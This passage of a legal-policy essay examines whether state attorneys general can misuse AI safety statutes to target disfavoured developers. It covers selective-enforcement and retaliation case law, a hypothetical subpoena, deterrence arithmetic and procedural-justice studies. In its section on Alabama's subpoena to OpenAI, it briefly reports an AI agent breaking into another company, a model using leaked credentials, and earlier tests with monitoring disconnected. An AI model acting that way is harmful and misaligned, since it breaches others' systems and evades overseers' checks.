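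The justices insisted that such claims can be proved, citing an 1886 case in which San Francisco had refused laundry permits to 200 Chinese applicants and granted them to 80 non-Chinese applicants under similar conditions.

Frontier AI has far fewer developers to compare than the 280 applicants in Yick Wo v. Hopkins. Suppose that six developers all miss a reporting deadline and the office sues one. An office choosing at random would sue a particular competitor of a donor one time in six, so the choice alone proves little. The same result twice would have a one in 36 chance, but six developers are unlikely to commit the same violation even once.

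Courts also define "similar" strictly. Punch and Jurists' *U.S. v. Smith* (2000) reports that the Eleventh Circuit counts only someone who committed the same offense in much the same way, with evidence at least as strong. An attorney general could distinguish almost any two AI incidents under that test, because one model was more capable or one company came forward sooner. A target may not even know about a competitor's violation. California, for example, exempts incident reports from its public records law.

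*Armstrong* left open whether a defendant whose prosecutors admit a discriminatory purpose must still point to similar offenders who were not prosecuted. The Court also noted that it had never decided whether a judge should dismiss a case brought for a racial reason, so even a company that proved its claim might not escape the penalty.

### A class of one

The law forbids officials from choosing an enforcement target based on race, religion or speech. Competing with a donor to the attorney general is not one of those grounds, so a company singled out for that reason needs another legal theory to challenge the enforcement.

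The best candidate for a legal test is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000). When Grace Olech asked her village to connect her house to the water supply, it demanded rights over a 33-foot strip of her land, though it had asked other property owners for only 15 feet. She said the village was retaliating for a lawsuit she had won against it. The Court held that a single person, a "class of one", can sue if officials intentionally treated her differently from others in a similar position without a rational basis. She didn't have to prove spite. Justice Stephen Breyer agreed with the result but relied on the alleged ill will, because he thought requiring it would stop ordinary zoning mistakes from becoming constitutional cases.

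Eight years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008) barred such claims by public employees. The ruling covers only employment, but its reasoning applies more broadly. Olech could point to a clear standard of 15 feet, whereas some official decisions depend on individual judgment. The Court gave the example of an officer on a busy highway who tickets one speeder among many. That driver has no equal protection claim unless the officer chose on a basis such as race or sex.

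Lower courts have used this reasoning to protect enforcement decisions. In *Alfred Flowers v. City of Minneapolis* (2009), the Eighth Circuit barred class-of-one challenges to a police officer's investigative choices. In the Seventh Circuit's *John Beales v. City of Plymouth*, a tavern owner admitted everything the city had punished him for, including occasionally serving minors, but complained that the tavern across the street had done worse and received fewer sanctions. The court treated his complaint as an objection to prosecutorial discretion.

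Courts disagree on how to treat claims of selective enforcement. In *Analytical Diagnostics v. Kusel*, a laboratory accused New York health officials of malicious scrutiny. The laboratory lost, but the Second Circuit declined to rule out every claim about a discretionary decision. Nahmod Law (2013), a civil rights law blog, describes a 2012 case in which the Seventh Circuit's judges could not agree on whether a plaintiff who claims to have been singled out, known as a "class of one", has to prove a bad motive.

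An AI company could argue that a 72-hour deadline is as clear as a 15-foot strip. The office would reply that a speed limit is clear too, but police can still choose which speeders to stop, and that it has the same discretion over which companies to pursue. The office would probably win in most of the country.

### The motive

A company that claims retaliation has to show that it said something the First Amendment protects and that officials punished it for saying so. It doesn't necessarily need to find a competitor that the office spared. Judge Lin used this test in Anthropic's case, and the way the test divides the burden of proof goes back to *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977).

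Fred Doyle, an Ohio teacher, called a radio station about his school's new dress code for teachers. He also made obscene gestures at students. The school board let him go, and the Supreme Court ruled that once he had shown the call was a substantial factor in that decision, the board had to prove that it would have let him go anyway. Without that defense, an employee who expected to be fired for misconduct could protect himself by saying something controversial.

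After a real incident, an attorney general can likewise answer that the office would have investigated any developer whose agent broke into another company, whatever that developer had said about the governor.

*Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019) added an obstacle that comes before any weighing of motives. A claim of retaliatory arrest generally fails if the officers had probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed an offense. The Court made an exception for offenses that rarely lead to arrest, such as jaywalking, when objective evidence shows that officers did not arrest similar people who had not spoken out. *Gonzalez v. Trevino* (2024) loosened the exception by letting a Texas councilwoman rely on a survey of a decade of local charges, none of which resembled hers.

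The Supreme Court has not decided whether the probable-cause rule covers civil subpoenas. If it does, a proven violation would defeat most retaliation claims by AI companies. Evidence like the councilwoman's survey of a decade of cases would be hard to collect, because the first safety statute took effect only in January 2026.

Officials can also hurt a speaker by pressuring the companies it depends on. In *NRA v. Vullo*, the gun-rights group alleged that New York regulator Maria Vullo had told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing its other violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. Some of the insurance sold to NRA members did break New York law. The Supreme Court held unanimously that Vullo could pursue those violations and criticize the NRA, but could not use threats of enforcement to punish its advocacy.

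An attorney general who offered a cloud provider leniency for dropping an outspoken AI developer would face the same objection, even if the provider had broken the law. But the developer might not win damages. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. Officials who do the same now will find that defense harder to use.

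### Media Matters v. Paxton

Elon Musk's dispute with Media Matters, a nonprofit that monitors conservative media, produced a much stronger retaliation claim. The D.C. Circuit's *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025) recounts the events. On November 16, 2023, the group's reporter Eric Hananoki wrote that Musk's social network, X, was showing ads for companies such as Apple and IBM next to pro-Nazi posts. Two days later Musk promised "a thermonuclear lawsuit". The next day Stephen Miller, an adviser to Donald Trump, posted that fraud is both a civil and a criminal violation and that there were many conservative state attorneys general. Musk replied that this was interesting, and Missouri's attorney general answered that his team was looking into it.

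On November 20, X sued Media Matters and Hananoki in a federal court in Texas. The same day, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced an investigation of Media Matters under his state's consumer protection law, which bars businesses from disparaging others with false statements of fact. His office then demanded records of the group's funding for its work on X, its communications about Musk's purchase of the company, and its contacts with major advertisers. Paxton told one interviewer that his office had learned of the matter from Musk's lawsuit and reports about it. In another interview, he urged other attorneys general to investigate.

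Media Matters sued Paxton in Washington, where it is based. A federal judge blocked the demand on April 12, 2024, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the order on May 30, 2025. Paxton had supplied much of the evidence himself in a press release that tied the investigation to the group's reporting and called Media Matters a "radical anti-free speech organization". Media Matters also showed that its editors had declined to publish two of Hananoki's articles and that other organizations had limited their work with the group.

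Paxton also argued that a court in Washington had no power over a Texas official. The judges disagreed, partly because he had sent the demand there by FedEx and hired someone to deliver it by hand. Regulatory Oversight, a legal blog, saw the decision as a sign that federal courts are becoming more willing to hear cases against attorneys general from other states. An AI company in California may therefore be able to fight a Texas subpoena closer to home.

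The decision is a weaker precedent than the facts suggest. Paxton never denied in the trial court that his investigation was retaliatory, and on appeal he failed to properly contest that it would deter speech or that the article had prompted the investigation. An office with a better defense would make the target prove both points. The ruling also concerned a temporary order, not a final judgment.

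The judges did not decide whether Musk had asked Paxton to act. Media Matters' announcement of the D.C. Circuit's ruling in its favor quotes the group's president, Angelo Carusone, as saying that Musk encouraged Republican attorneys general to harass critics. Musk's reply to Miller gives that some support. The matching dates also hint at coordination, but Musk had announced his lawsuit two days in advance, so Paxton could have prepared his announcement without speaking to him.

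The Media Matters case is only partly comparable to an AI dispute. Media Matters was a critic of X, and its article was both the alleged violation and the protected speech. By contrast, a developer that misses a reporting deadline has broken a rule that has little to do with its opinions.

### When a subpoena reaches federal court

Paxton's demand had no force until a Texas court enforced it, and federal courts disagreed about whether the recipient of such a demand had yet suffered an injury, which a federal case requires. Paxton had sent Twitter a similar demand after it banned Trump, before Musk bought the company. Twitter lost in the Ninth Circuit in 2022 because its claims about chilled speech were too vague. Judge Henderson, who later dissented in Anthropic's case, thought that most of Media Matters' injuries were self-inflicted. She agreed to uphold the order only because other groups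 had pulled back from working with Media Matters.

The Supreme Court answered much of this question in its ruling for First Choice, a New Jersey pregnancy counseling group. According to King & Spalding, before the state's attorney general subpoenaed the group, he had created a "Reproductive Rights Strike Force" and issued a consumer alert about organizations that allegedly gave misleading information on abortion. Fischer reported in *Supreme Court Sides With Anti-Abortion Centers in Subpoena Fight* that New Jersey was one of several states where Democratic officials investigated centers like First Choice.

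The subpoena demanded the names, phone numbers, addresses and employers of donors, except those who had given through one particular web page. Two lower courts threw out First Choice's suit because no state court had yet ordered the group to comply. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for all nine justices, found that the injury began with the demand. According to the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *United States Supreme Court Decision*, he cited donors' sworn statements that they would have been less likely to give if they had known the state might learn their names, and reasoned that the subpoena hung over the group "like 'a sword of Damocles'" whether or not anyone enforced it. He also found that New Jersey's request for a court order keeping the names confidential did not remove the injury, because donors also feared disclosure to the government.

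The ruling lets a target make its argument earlier, but the target still has to win it. Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026), in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, expect recipients to use the threat of a federal suit to negotiate narrower demands, and think donors may also be able to sue. These lawyers work at Jenner & Block, which helped the film studios against Google.

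An attorney general can also respond by filing in state court first. Under a doctrine from *Younger v. Harris* (1971), federal judges usually stay out of a state enforcement case that is already under way, unless state officials are acting in bad faith.

### The rival behind the case

Alder may prefer to sue Birch, the company that complained. That suit would face the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which protects people who ask the government to act, even for selfish reasons, and is named for two Supreme Court antitrust cases. In *Noerr* (1961), railroads campaigned for laws that would hurt truckers and disguised their publicity as the work of independent groups. In *Pennington* (1965), large coal companies and the miners' union allegedly pressed the labor secretary to set a minimum wage that small mines selling to a federal power agency could not afford. Salop and Scheffman modeled this strategy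 of raising rivals' costs almost two decades later. The Court held that antitrust law does not punish such lobbying, even when its purpose is to eliminate competition.

The protection does not cover a sham. *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993) set a two-part test for lawsuits:

1. The judge asks whether the suit was objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win. If it had a reasonable basis, the protection holds, however spiteful the motive.
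2. If the suit was baseless, the judge asks whether the company was using the process itself, as opposed to the result, to interfere with a competitor's business.

Birch would do badly on motive, because it profits as soon as customers hear of the investigation and has little need for the state to win. But a judge never considers motive if Alder really did report its incident late, so a competitor that exploits a true violation is safe from this kind of suit.

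Alder would gain nothing by proving that Birch and the attorney general agreed on the plan. In *City of Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising* (1991), a dominant billboard company with close ties to local politicians won an ordinance that kept a newcomer out. The Supreme Court refused to make an exception for conspiracies with officials, and left bribery to other laws. A pattern of baseless filings can lose protection, and so can some deliberate lies, as the Federal Trade Commission maintained in the Unocal case.

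Courts are stricter when an interested party runs the case. In *Young v. United States ex rel. Vuitton* (1987), the Supreme Court overturned criminal contempt convictions because the trial judge had appointed lawyers for Vuitton, the handbag maker, to prosecute people accused of violating an order protecting its trademark. That rule concerns criminal prosecutors, and it may not apply to an attorney general who reviews and signs a competitor's draft, because he keeps formal control. The judge who blocked Jim Hood's subpoena to Google relied on Hood's own conduct.

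### One subpoena, six objections

Suppose Alder reports a critical safety incident to New York a week late. Lawyers for its rival, Birch, write a subpoena with 40 requests, and the attorney general signs it unchanged. Thirty-eight requests concern the incident, one covers Alder's correspondence with nonprofits it supports, and one covers how Alder trains its models, a subject that would interest Birch more than the state. Alder has also lobbied against a bill that the attorney general favors.

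| Alder's objection | What it has to show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The office singled it out | The office spared a developer with a closely matching violation | Fails unless Alder learns of one, and perhaps even then |
| The subpoena punishes its lobbying | The lobbying was a substantial factor; the office can answer that it would have acted anyway | Fails, because the late report explains the investigation |
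| Birch broke antitrust law | The complaint was baseless | Fails, because the violation is real |
| Birch's lawyers wrote the subpoena | The attorney general gave up control of the case | Probably fails, because the attorney general signed it |
| The state has no business reading its letters to nonprofits | The request deters people from working with those groups | Good chance, possibly in federal court |
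| The request about training is irrelevant and exposes trade secrets | The request goes beyond the incident, or confidentiality terms are too weak | Good chance of narrowing or protecting it in state court |

Alder might get rid of two requests, but it would have to answer the other 38. Birch would still get the investigation it wanted.

If the attorney general wrote in an email that Alder deserved a subpoena for its lobbying, the outcome could change, because the office would have to prove that it would have sent the subpoena anyway. But Alder is unlikely to see such an email in time. It may not even learn who drafted the subpoena unless Birch's lawyers leave traces in the file, as the film studios' lawyers did.

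Courts can sometimes stop an improper case, but they will rarely order the state to bring one. If Birch had also reported an incident late, Alder could not make the state take action against Birch. In *Linda R.S. v. Richard D.* (1973), a mother wanted Texas to prosecute her child's father for failing to pay support, and the Supreme Court held that a private citizen has no legally recognized interest in the prosecution of someone else.

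### The case for deference

Judges have good reasons for making selective-enforcement claims hard to win. The U.S. Supreme Court warned in *Wayte* that examining prosecutors' motives delays proceedings, discourages enforcement and reveals the government's strategy. In *Engquist*, it was more concerned that governments would have to defend against a multitude of claims than that weak claims would succeed.

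Twenty attorneys general, led by those of Massachusetts and Washington State, made a similar argument in a brief in First Choice's case. They said that they often subpoena witnesses who are not suspected of anything, and that many investigations end once the answers arrive. They feared that automatic access to federal court would bring expensive litigation long before any constitutional question was ready to decide. The Court ruled against New Jersey anyway, but it considered only a demand that burdened First Amendment rights.

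Wayte's case supports the worry about delay. He had admitted in writing that he had not registered, but arguments over the government's files and motives lasted from his indictment in July 1982 until the Supreme Court's ruling in March 1985, and he had not yet stood trial. In the Media Matters case, a year and a half passed between Paxton's demand and the appeal ruling. An AI developer could release several new models in that time, and an office investigating a dangerous one might get its answers too late to be useful.

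Frontier developers can also afford to litigate over every request. Illinois gave its attorney general $85.7 million for a year, which is about half a day of revenue at Anthropic's reported rate. If any plausible story about a rival's or donor's influence could halt an inquiry, a company of that size would always have one to offer.

These arguments justify making it hard to stop an investigation. They are a weaker reason for refusing to look at evidence of motive, as *Armstrong* requires when a defendant can't name someone whom prosecutors spared. The trial judge in Wayte's case used a more limited method, reading the disputed documents privately and at first ordering the government to hand over only two sentences and three paragraphs. The government resisted even that order, which caused part of the delay.

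A judge can also let an inquiry continue while dealing separately with the requests that look improper. In Alder's case, the state could collect everything it needed about the incident while the court considered the two requests unrelated to safety, which covered training methods and letters to nonprofits. Deference is much easier to defend for the other 38, which are about safety.

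## Does expected favouritism weaken real safety enforcement?

Courts rarely stop an investigation because of how an attorney general chose the target, so AI companies have to plan around what they expect attorneys general to do. Expected favoritism could weaken safety enforcement because companies may gain less from being safe. They and their employees may also become less willing to cooperate with an office they think is unfair, even when they have little to lose by cooperating.

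### What a company gains by being safe

A law deters unsafe conduct only if an unsafe company is more likely to face action than a safe one. The deterrent is the cost of an action to the company, C, times the difference between those two chances:

deterrent = C × (p_unsafe − p_safe)

Suppose an investigation and lawsuit would cost a developer $100 million in legal fees, delays and lost customers. An even-handed office acts against 30 percent of unsafe developers and, by mistake, against 5 percent of safe ones. Being safe then cuts a developer's expected cost from $30 million to $5 million, a saving of $25 million.

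Now suppose that the office dislikes one developer and protects another.

| Developer | Chance of action if unsafe | Chance of action if safe | Deterrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated even-handedly | 30% | 5% | $25 million |
| Disfavored | 35% | 25% | $10 million |
| Favored | 5% | 1% | $4 million |

A safety measure that costs $15 million would pay for itself under even-handed enforcement, but not for the favored developer or the disfavored one. The disfavored developer faces more enforcement than before, so someone who only counted cases might think the law had become stricter for it. But $25 million of its $35 million expected cost would remain however careful it was, so taking more care could save it at most $10 million.

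Both developers would do better to spend the money on politics. If the disfavored developer were unsafe, winning the office's favor would cut its expected cost from $35 million to $5 million, which saves three times as much as becoming safe would. The favored developer has just as much to lose by falling out of favor.

These figures are invented, and the result for the disfavored developer depends heavily on the 25 percent. If the office watched that developer closely but acted only on real violations, the chances might be 45 and 5 percent, and the deterrent would rise to $40 million. A competitor that reports only true violations could also strengthen the deterrent for its target. Hostility weakens the deterrent when it leads to cases against safe companies.

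The deterrent also depends on how much a safe company must spend to clear its name. If an action cost a safe developer only $20 million, the deterrent for the disfavored developer would be $30 million, slightly more than the $29 million under even-handed enforcement. The deterrent for the favored developer would still be less than $5 million, because the office would hardly ever act when that developer was unsafe.

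Favour from one attorney general removes only part of a company's risk. Other states and injured customers can still sue, and a serious accident would drive away business regardless of what any attorney general did. Favouritism would do more damage under the frontier safety statutes, where only three attorneys general can sue for the penalties.

### Fair treatment and obedience

The argument about cooperation comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he studied residents of Chicago and found that people obey the law partly because they regard the authorities as legitimate, meaning entitled to make and enforce rules. People judge legitimacy more by how fairly officials treat them, which researchers call procedural justice, than by whether they win or lose.

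Rorie, Simpson and colleagues (2018), in *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior*, list six things that Tyler thought people look for:

- a chance to tell their side
- consistent treatment of different people
- impartial officials
- accurate decisions
- a way to correct mistakes
- respect

Favoritism violates the second and third directly. Even if an office were polite, got its facts right and let a company explain itself, the company could still object that a friend of the attorney general had done the same thing and gone unpunished. *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* (2023), a guide for public health researchers, likewise treats neutral decisions and respectful treatment as separate parts of fairness.

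Several later studies of individuals support Tyler, including a randomized trial of police traffic stops in Queensland, Australia. Murphy, Bradford and Jackson surveyed 359 tax offenders three times and found that fair treatment affected compliance through the offenders' belief that the authority was legitimate (abstract reprinted in the American Judges Association's *Procedural Fairness Works*, 2015).

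Corruption seems to reduce the benefit of treating people fairly. A study listed in *Recent Publications on Procedural Fairness* (2017) used a survey of 52,444 people in 27 European countries. It found that fair treatment by the police did much more to increase trust in the police and willingness to obey the law where corruption was low than where it was high. The survey covered police rather than attorneys general, and it measured attitudes at one time, not behavior. But if the pattern carries over, an honest attorney general would gain less cooperation by acting fairly once companies had come to expect favoritism from other attorneys general.

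### Tests on regulated companies

Studies of companies have found weaker effects than studies of individuals. Much of the company research comes from Australian nursing homes, where government inspectors rated 410 homes on 31 standards, such as health care, privacy and safety. Researchers interviewed the directors about how the inspectors had treated them and what they expected to happen if they broke the rules.

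*Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (Braithwaite and Makkai, 1991) used these interviews to see whether managers respond to the threat of punishment. Directors who thought inspectors would detect violations ran somewhat more compliant homes. Whether they expected punishment to be likely or severe made no difference. *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1994), a later study of the same homes, again found partial support for an effect of detection. If AI companies behave the same way, favoritism does the most harm when it keeps an office from looking for violations.

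The nursing home studies of deterrence measured the punishment managers expected for breaking the rules, but not the punishment they expected even if they followed them. For each of five sanctions, the researchers multiplied the perceived chance of detection, the chance of punishment and its severity. The studies therefore can't show how managers behave when they expect punishment either way.

*Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1996) tested whether homes improved more between inspections if their directors considered the process fair. Inspectors returned to 341 of the homes, usually 18 to 20 months after the first visit. Among the 192 homes in the main analysis, overall fairness had no statistically significant effect. The best estimate was that a home whose director gave the highest possible fairness score would meet 1.5 more standards than one whose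 director gave the lowest. The data were consistent with anything from about two fewer standards to about five more, so the study can't rule out a useful effect.

Homes did improve more when their directors felt that inspectors had listened to them and when inspectors used more praise. Directors who thought the process was fair were also much happier with the inspection program, but that doesn't show that they complied more.

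Makkai and Braithwaite's study is a poor test of favoritism, because 84 percent of directors agreed that inspectors had shown no bias against them and only about 2 percent disagreed. The question was also about personal characteristics such as race and sex, not political connections. They thought that impartiality might matter more in industries less content with their regulators.

Rorie and colleagues studied environmental managers in the United States. The researchers wrote to 7,292 people in late 2008 and early 2009, and 717 took part, about 12 percent of those who received the letter. Participants read short invented stories, such as one about a manager who released a toxic substance far above the legal limit, and rated how likely they would be to do the same. They also rated statements about fairness and the law.

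Fairness and legitimacy had little effect on the answers. People who thought officials should treat similar people consistently were no less willing to break the rules. Some beliefs about impartiality and the duty to obey made people less willing to ignore a regulator's direct order, but not less willing to release toxins or mislabel waste. Severe penalties discouraged only the toxic release, and the likelihood of punishment had no clear effect on any of the three offenses. Rorie and colleagues concluded that fairness matters mainly when managers deal with regulators directly.

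However, they measured whether people valued fair treatment, not whether people expected it. A manager can think impartiality is very important without expecting it. The low response rate may also have left mostly conscientious managers in the sample.

The evidence from individuals therefore applies only partly to companies. The nursing homes in these studies were small, and a frontier developer has lawyers and executives who can estimate the cost of a lawsuit better than a nursing director can. Resentment may still affect what a company does. The head of an American nursing home trade association told Makkai and Braithwaite that an administrator who thought a fine was unfair would "spite the bureaucrats by cutting the meat and eggs expenditure". He had an interest in opposing fines, but an AI company could also pay a penalty out of its safety budget.

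If fairness matters mainly in direct dealings, it should matter most for companies that meet regularly with an attorney general's office, as OpenAI has agreed to do in California. Most developers have little contact with most offices. Expected favoritism probably affects their compliance more by changing how they weigh the risk of penalties than by reducing their respect for the law.

### Reporting an incident

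State safety statutes require developers to report their own critical incidents, so an office may never learn of an incident that a developer does not report.

Suppose a developer discovers an incident that nobody outside the company knows about. If it reports the incident, it faces a 10 percent chance of an enforcement action that costs $100 million, so reporting has an expected cost of $10 million. If it says nothing, there is a 20 percent chance that the office finds out and brings an action, which would have a higher cost of $150 million because the company concealed the incident. Silence therefore has an expected cost of $30 million, three times that of reporting.

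The office might act on 40 percent of a disfavored developer's reports. Reporting would then cost that developer $40 million on average, more than staying silent. A favored developer has little reason to care whether it reports. If the office acts on only 2 percent of that developer's reports and 10 percent of the hidden incidents it discovers, reporting costs the developer $2 million on average and silence costs $3 million.

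These figures are invented too, and companies often can't keep an incident secret. KQ2's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the July intrusion the same month, before any state had subpoenaed it over the intrusion. But Hugging Face had already told the FBI, so the disclosure is weak evidence of what a company would do if it were the only one that knew.

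Alabama's use of the disclosure may matter more to other companies. In its August subpoena, the Alabama Attorney General's Office quoted OpenAI's blog post and used the company's phrases to define what it wanted, such as every case in which a model had used login details exposed online. A lawyer advising another developer might now recommend publishing a shorter account. But OpenAI kept publishing after a spokesperson promised to send a technical report to government authorities and make the findings public, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. By mid-September the company had published findings and described new security measures, as Knowles (2026) reported in *Katherine Robertson*.

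Katherine Robertson, the chief counsel leading Alabama's investigation, said she wanted OpenAI to tell the state honestly what it had done wrong. The request is reasonable, but a company that admits a mistake to one state may have to defend it in another. The defense lawyer Ashley Taylor expected Alabama to share OpenAI's answers with other states, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *OpenAI Subpoenaed Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). If offices share evidence, a company's willingness to confess depends on the office it trusts least, even if the office asking is fair.

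The link between expected favouritism and incident reports is still an inference. California's statute is less than a year old and keeps incident reports confidential, so outsiders can't compare how readily favoured and disfavoured companies report. Fear of handing evidence to a hostile office would be strongest in Illinois, where reports will go directly to the attorney general.

### The names of employees who raised concerns

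Tyler's findings probably apply better to employees than to their companies, because employees decide as individuals whether to speak up. An engineer has more reason to report a danger to an attorney general they trust, and may keep quiet about a real danger if they think the office is attacking the company on behalf of a politician or a competitor.

Alabama's subpoena could affect this decision. It requested the identity of every OpenAI employee, officer and agent who had raised a concern about "the safety or security of any model testing" (request 8), and all documents relating to those concerns (request 9). The Alabama Attorney General's Office defined "identify" to include a person's name, home or business address, telephone number and email address.

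The Next Web pointed out that the request for names had no date limit and was not restricted to the test that led to the intrusion. The list would include an employee who had once told a manager privately that an unrelated test looked careless.

Seventeen days earlier, Alabama and 14 other states had demanded that OpenAI protect the same kind of people. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office, they told the company to ensure that nobody there faced "any adverse action" for protected whistleblowing or for reporting unlawful or harmful activities. The Next Web thought the letter and the subpoena worked together, since the states were both seeking the witnesses and trying to shield them.

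Alabama had good reasons to want the names. The best evidence that a company misled its customers about safety is often a written warning that its managers ignored. The states' letter cited press reports of warning signs, including earlier tests in which someone disconnected the monitoring systems. With the names, investigators could choose whom to interview instead of relying on the people OpenAI offered.

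The request also creates risks that the letter doesn't remove for those employees, who had chosen to tell OpenAI about their worries rather than a state government. To answer it, OpenAI would have to compile a list of its internal critics that its managers and lawyers could see. The letter had no legal force, so the employees' protection depends on whistleblower laws, which may not cover an informal complaint to a colleague. The list might also reach other states or come out in a lawsuit, where a future employer could read it.

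Employees who expect this may raise concerns in conversation rather than in writing. That would make a company less safe, because other staff could not look up the warnings later, and it would leave investigators with less evidence. This too is an inference, and sworn statements from AI employees, like those First Choice's donors gave, would be better evidence.

Alabama could have learned much of what it needed with less risk by first asking for warnings about the July test, with the people who raised them identified by job title. It could then have asked for the names of the few people whose evidence mattered.

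The employees' willingness to help will depend partly on what they think the office wants, although the breadth of the request is not evidence of favoritism. Robertson, who signed the subpoena, was also the Republican nominee to succeed Attorney General Steve Marshall. Knowles reported that in a CBS interview seven weeks before the election, she said there were "so many reasons to be paranoid of these companies". She also promised to follow the facts. An OpenAI engineer could reasonably see her either as an investigator who took safety seriously or as a candidate looking for votes.

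### Have AI companies gone quiet?

Evidence that AI companies have become afraid to speak mostly concerns the White House, not the states. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) recounts *Politico*'s June 2026 interviews with executives and advisers about recent federal interventions. The interventions included the June export controls on Anthropic, which came after Amazon's chief executive raised security concerns with the Treasury secretary, and pressure on OpenAI to limit the launch of its model Sol to about 20 approved partners.

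A policy adviser who works with several leading developers told *Politico* that the industry seemed to be "walking on eggshells", because companies feared that if they pushed too hard for clear rules, the government might respond with export controls or other punishment. This is one anonymous person's impression, so it is weak evidence about a whole industry. But it fits Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026), which described the administration as shaping the industry case by case, without clear rules. That leaves companies unsure what might provoke the administration.

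The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) and four other groups made a similar argument in a court brief supporting Anthropic. They warned that the sanctions on the company would send a "strong signal" that the government would punish anyone who disagreed with it (FIRE, 2026). This was a prediction by advocates for one side, and they gave no figure for how many companies had stopped speaking out.

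Other evidence suggests that people in the industry were still willing to speak. Less than two weeks after the sanctions, more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI asked California to make one of the state's safety laws stricter, The Next Web reported. Paul Lekas, who runs public policy at a software trade group, openly told *Politico* that the industry needed a formal process and was preparing a joint campaign for one. Companies may find it safer to speak through a trade group, because an official can't easily single out one member for what the group does.

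These examples don't settle the question either, because nobody can count the people who considered signing a brief and decided not to. Jeff Dean is also harder to punish than a junior engineer, and Anthropic could afford a long lawsuit.

Some state officials may also be discouraging companies from asking for rules. When CBS asked Robertson about technology executives who call for more AI regulation, she called it "CYA", slang for protecting oneself from blame. She thought these companies probably wanted a competitive advantage or perhaps had lost control of their AI. Her suspicion resembles David Sacks's charge against Anthropic, and it may sometimes be right. But if officials treat support for safety rules as a sign of guilt, companies have less reason to express it.

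Researchers could test whether expected favouritism makes companies disclose less by comparing the safety reports that companies published before and after the sanctions of February 2026. If companies out of favour with the government began publishing less about their failures while favoured ones did not, that would be good evidence of such an effect.

Opinion polls could help show what the public expects, but only if they asked whether people think attorneys general will treat AI companies alike. A poll on whether AI needs more regulation would not measure this, because someone can want strict rules and still distrust the officials who enforce them.

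### Whether suing powerful companies builds trust

Attorneys general can reply that doing nothing is the greater threat to their legitimacy. If people think the largest technology companies are above the law, an investigation of OpenAI is a way to prove them wrong. Robertson said that the public wants officials to "get to the truth", and that a state attorney general can respond faster than Congress. Taylor, who defends companies, thought Alabama's investigation was a warning to the whole industry to be "very careful about containment".

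Some research supports this reply. Rorie and colleagues cite studies which found that punishing violators reassures companies that obey the law, because it shows them that cheating isn't worth it. A developer that has spent heavily on secure test environments would presumably want a less careful competitor to be punished. Even a case prompted by a rival could reassure it, if the violation was real.

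But the reassurance depends on the law reaching other violators too. If one developer pays a penalty and a better-connected competitor escapes one for the same conduct, companies learn that they can break the law if they have friends in government. One visible case can't show whether the law applies to everyone or only to firms without connections, so companies will judge partly by what the office does about the next violation.

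The political makeup of a coalition also affects how people see its cases. Some readers learned of the 15 states' letter from a headline that named the signers' party, as in Mack's *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (2026). Those who distrust that party had a reason to doubt the letter before reading its contents. They had less reason to doubt the June subpoena, which came from 42 states of both parties, although bipartisan agreement does not show that the states would treat every company alike.

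Officials can also lose trust by announcing their conclusions too early. When Marshall announced Alabama's subpoena, the Alabama Attorney General's Office accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". Among other things, the subpoena requested a detailed description of the safety measures OpenAI had used in the test, so the state had publicly decided that there were no adequate measures before it received the answer. In the nursing home study, the only part of fairness associated with better compliance was directors' sense that inspectors had listened to them. An AI company that reads such an announcement has less reason to think its answers will make a difference.

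## Which rules make enforcement harder to misuse?

Attorneys general have few formal limits on how they choose and run a case, and the three views suggest different limits to add. People who worry about competitors want complainants to disclose their interests, and they want duties precise enough that anyone can check a complaint. People who worry about politicians want written findings and more than one office able to act. Defenders of the state cases would keep the states' powers and add audits. All three groups first have to decide who should enforce the law.

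### One enforcer or many

The main argument for a single federal enforcer is competence. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) argues that the federal government has far more money and expertise for complex regulation than any state, and that it can't quickly build the capacity to regulate AI after something goes wrong. A single office would also interpret a vague duty the same way for every company, and a company with a complaint about a competitor could not take it from state to state in search of a willing enforcer.

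The argument for many enforcers is that another can act when one will not. Under the Trump administration, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped a case against the bank Capital One, which had allegedly frozen the rate on one savings account while offering new customers a higher rate on a similarly named account. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued in May 2025. She then led 18 attorneys general from both parties in opposing a proposed class settlement as too small, Gibson Dunn reports, and in April 2026 a court approved a revised settlement worth $425 million. The bureau was cutting back all its work, so the case does not show favoritism toward the bank, but a backup enforcer would have been just as useful if there had been any.

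If each office independently has a 10 percent chance of being willing to attack a company for a rival or donor, and a 10 percent chance of being willing to protect a violator, then adding offices makes attacks more likely and protection less likely. This is because an attacker needs only one willing office, whereas a violator is safe only if every office protects it.

| Number of enforcers | Chance that at least one will attack | Chance that all will protect |
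|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 99.5% | Practically zero |

Real offices share parties, donors and outside lawyers, so the true differences would be smaller, but they should run in the same direction. Posner's worry about competitors and state officials fits the middle column.

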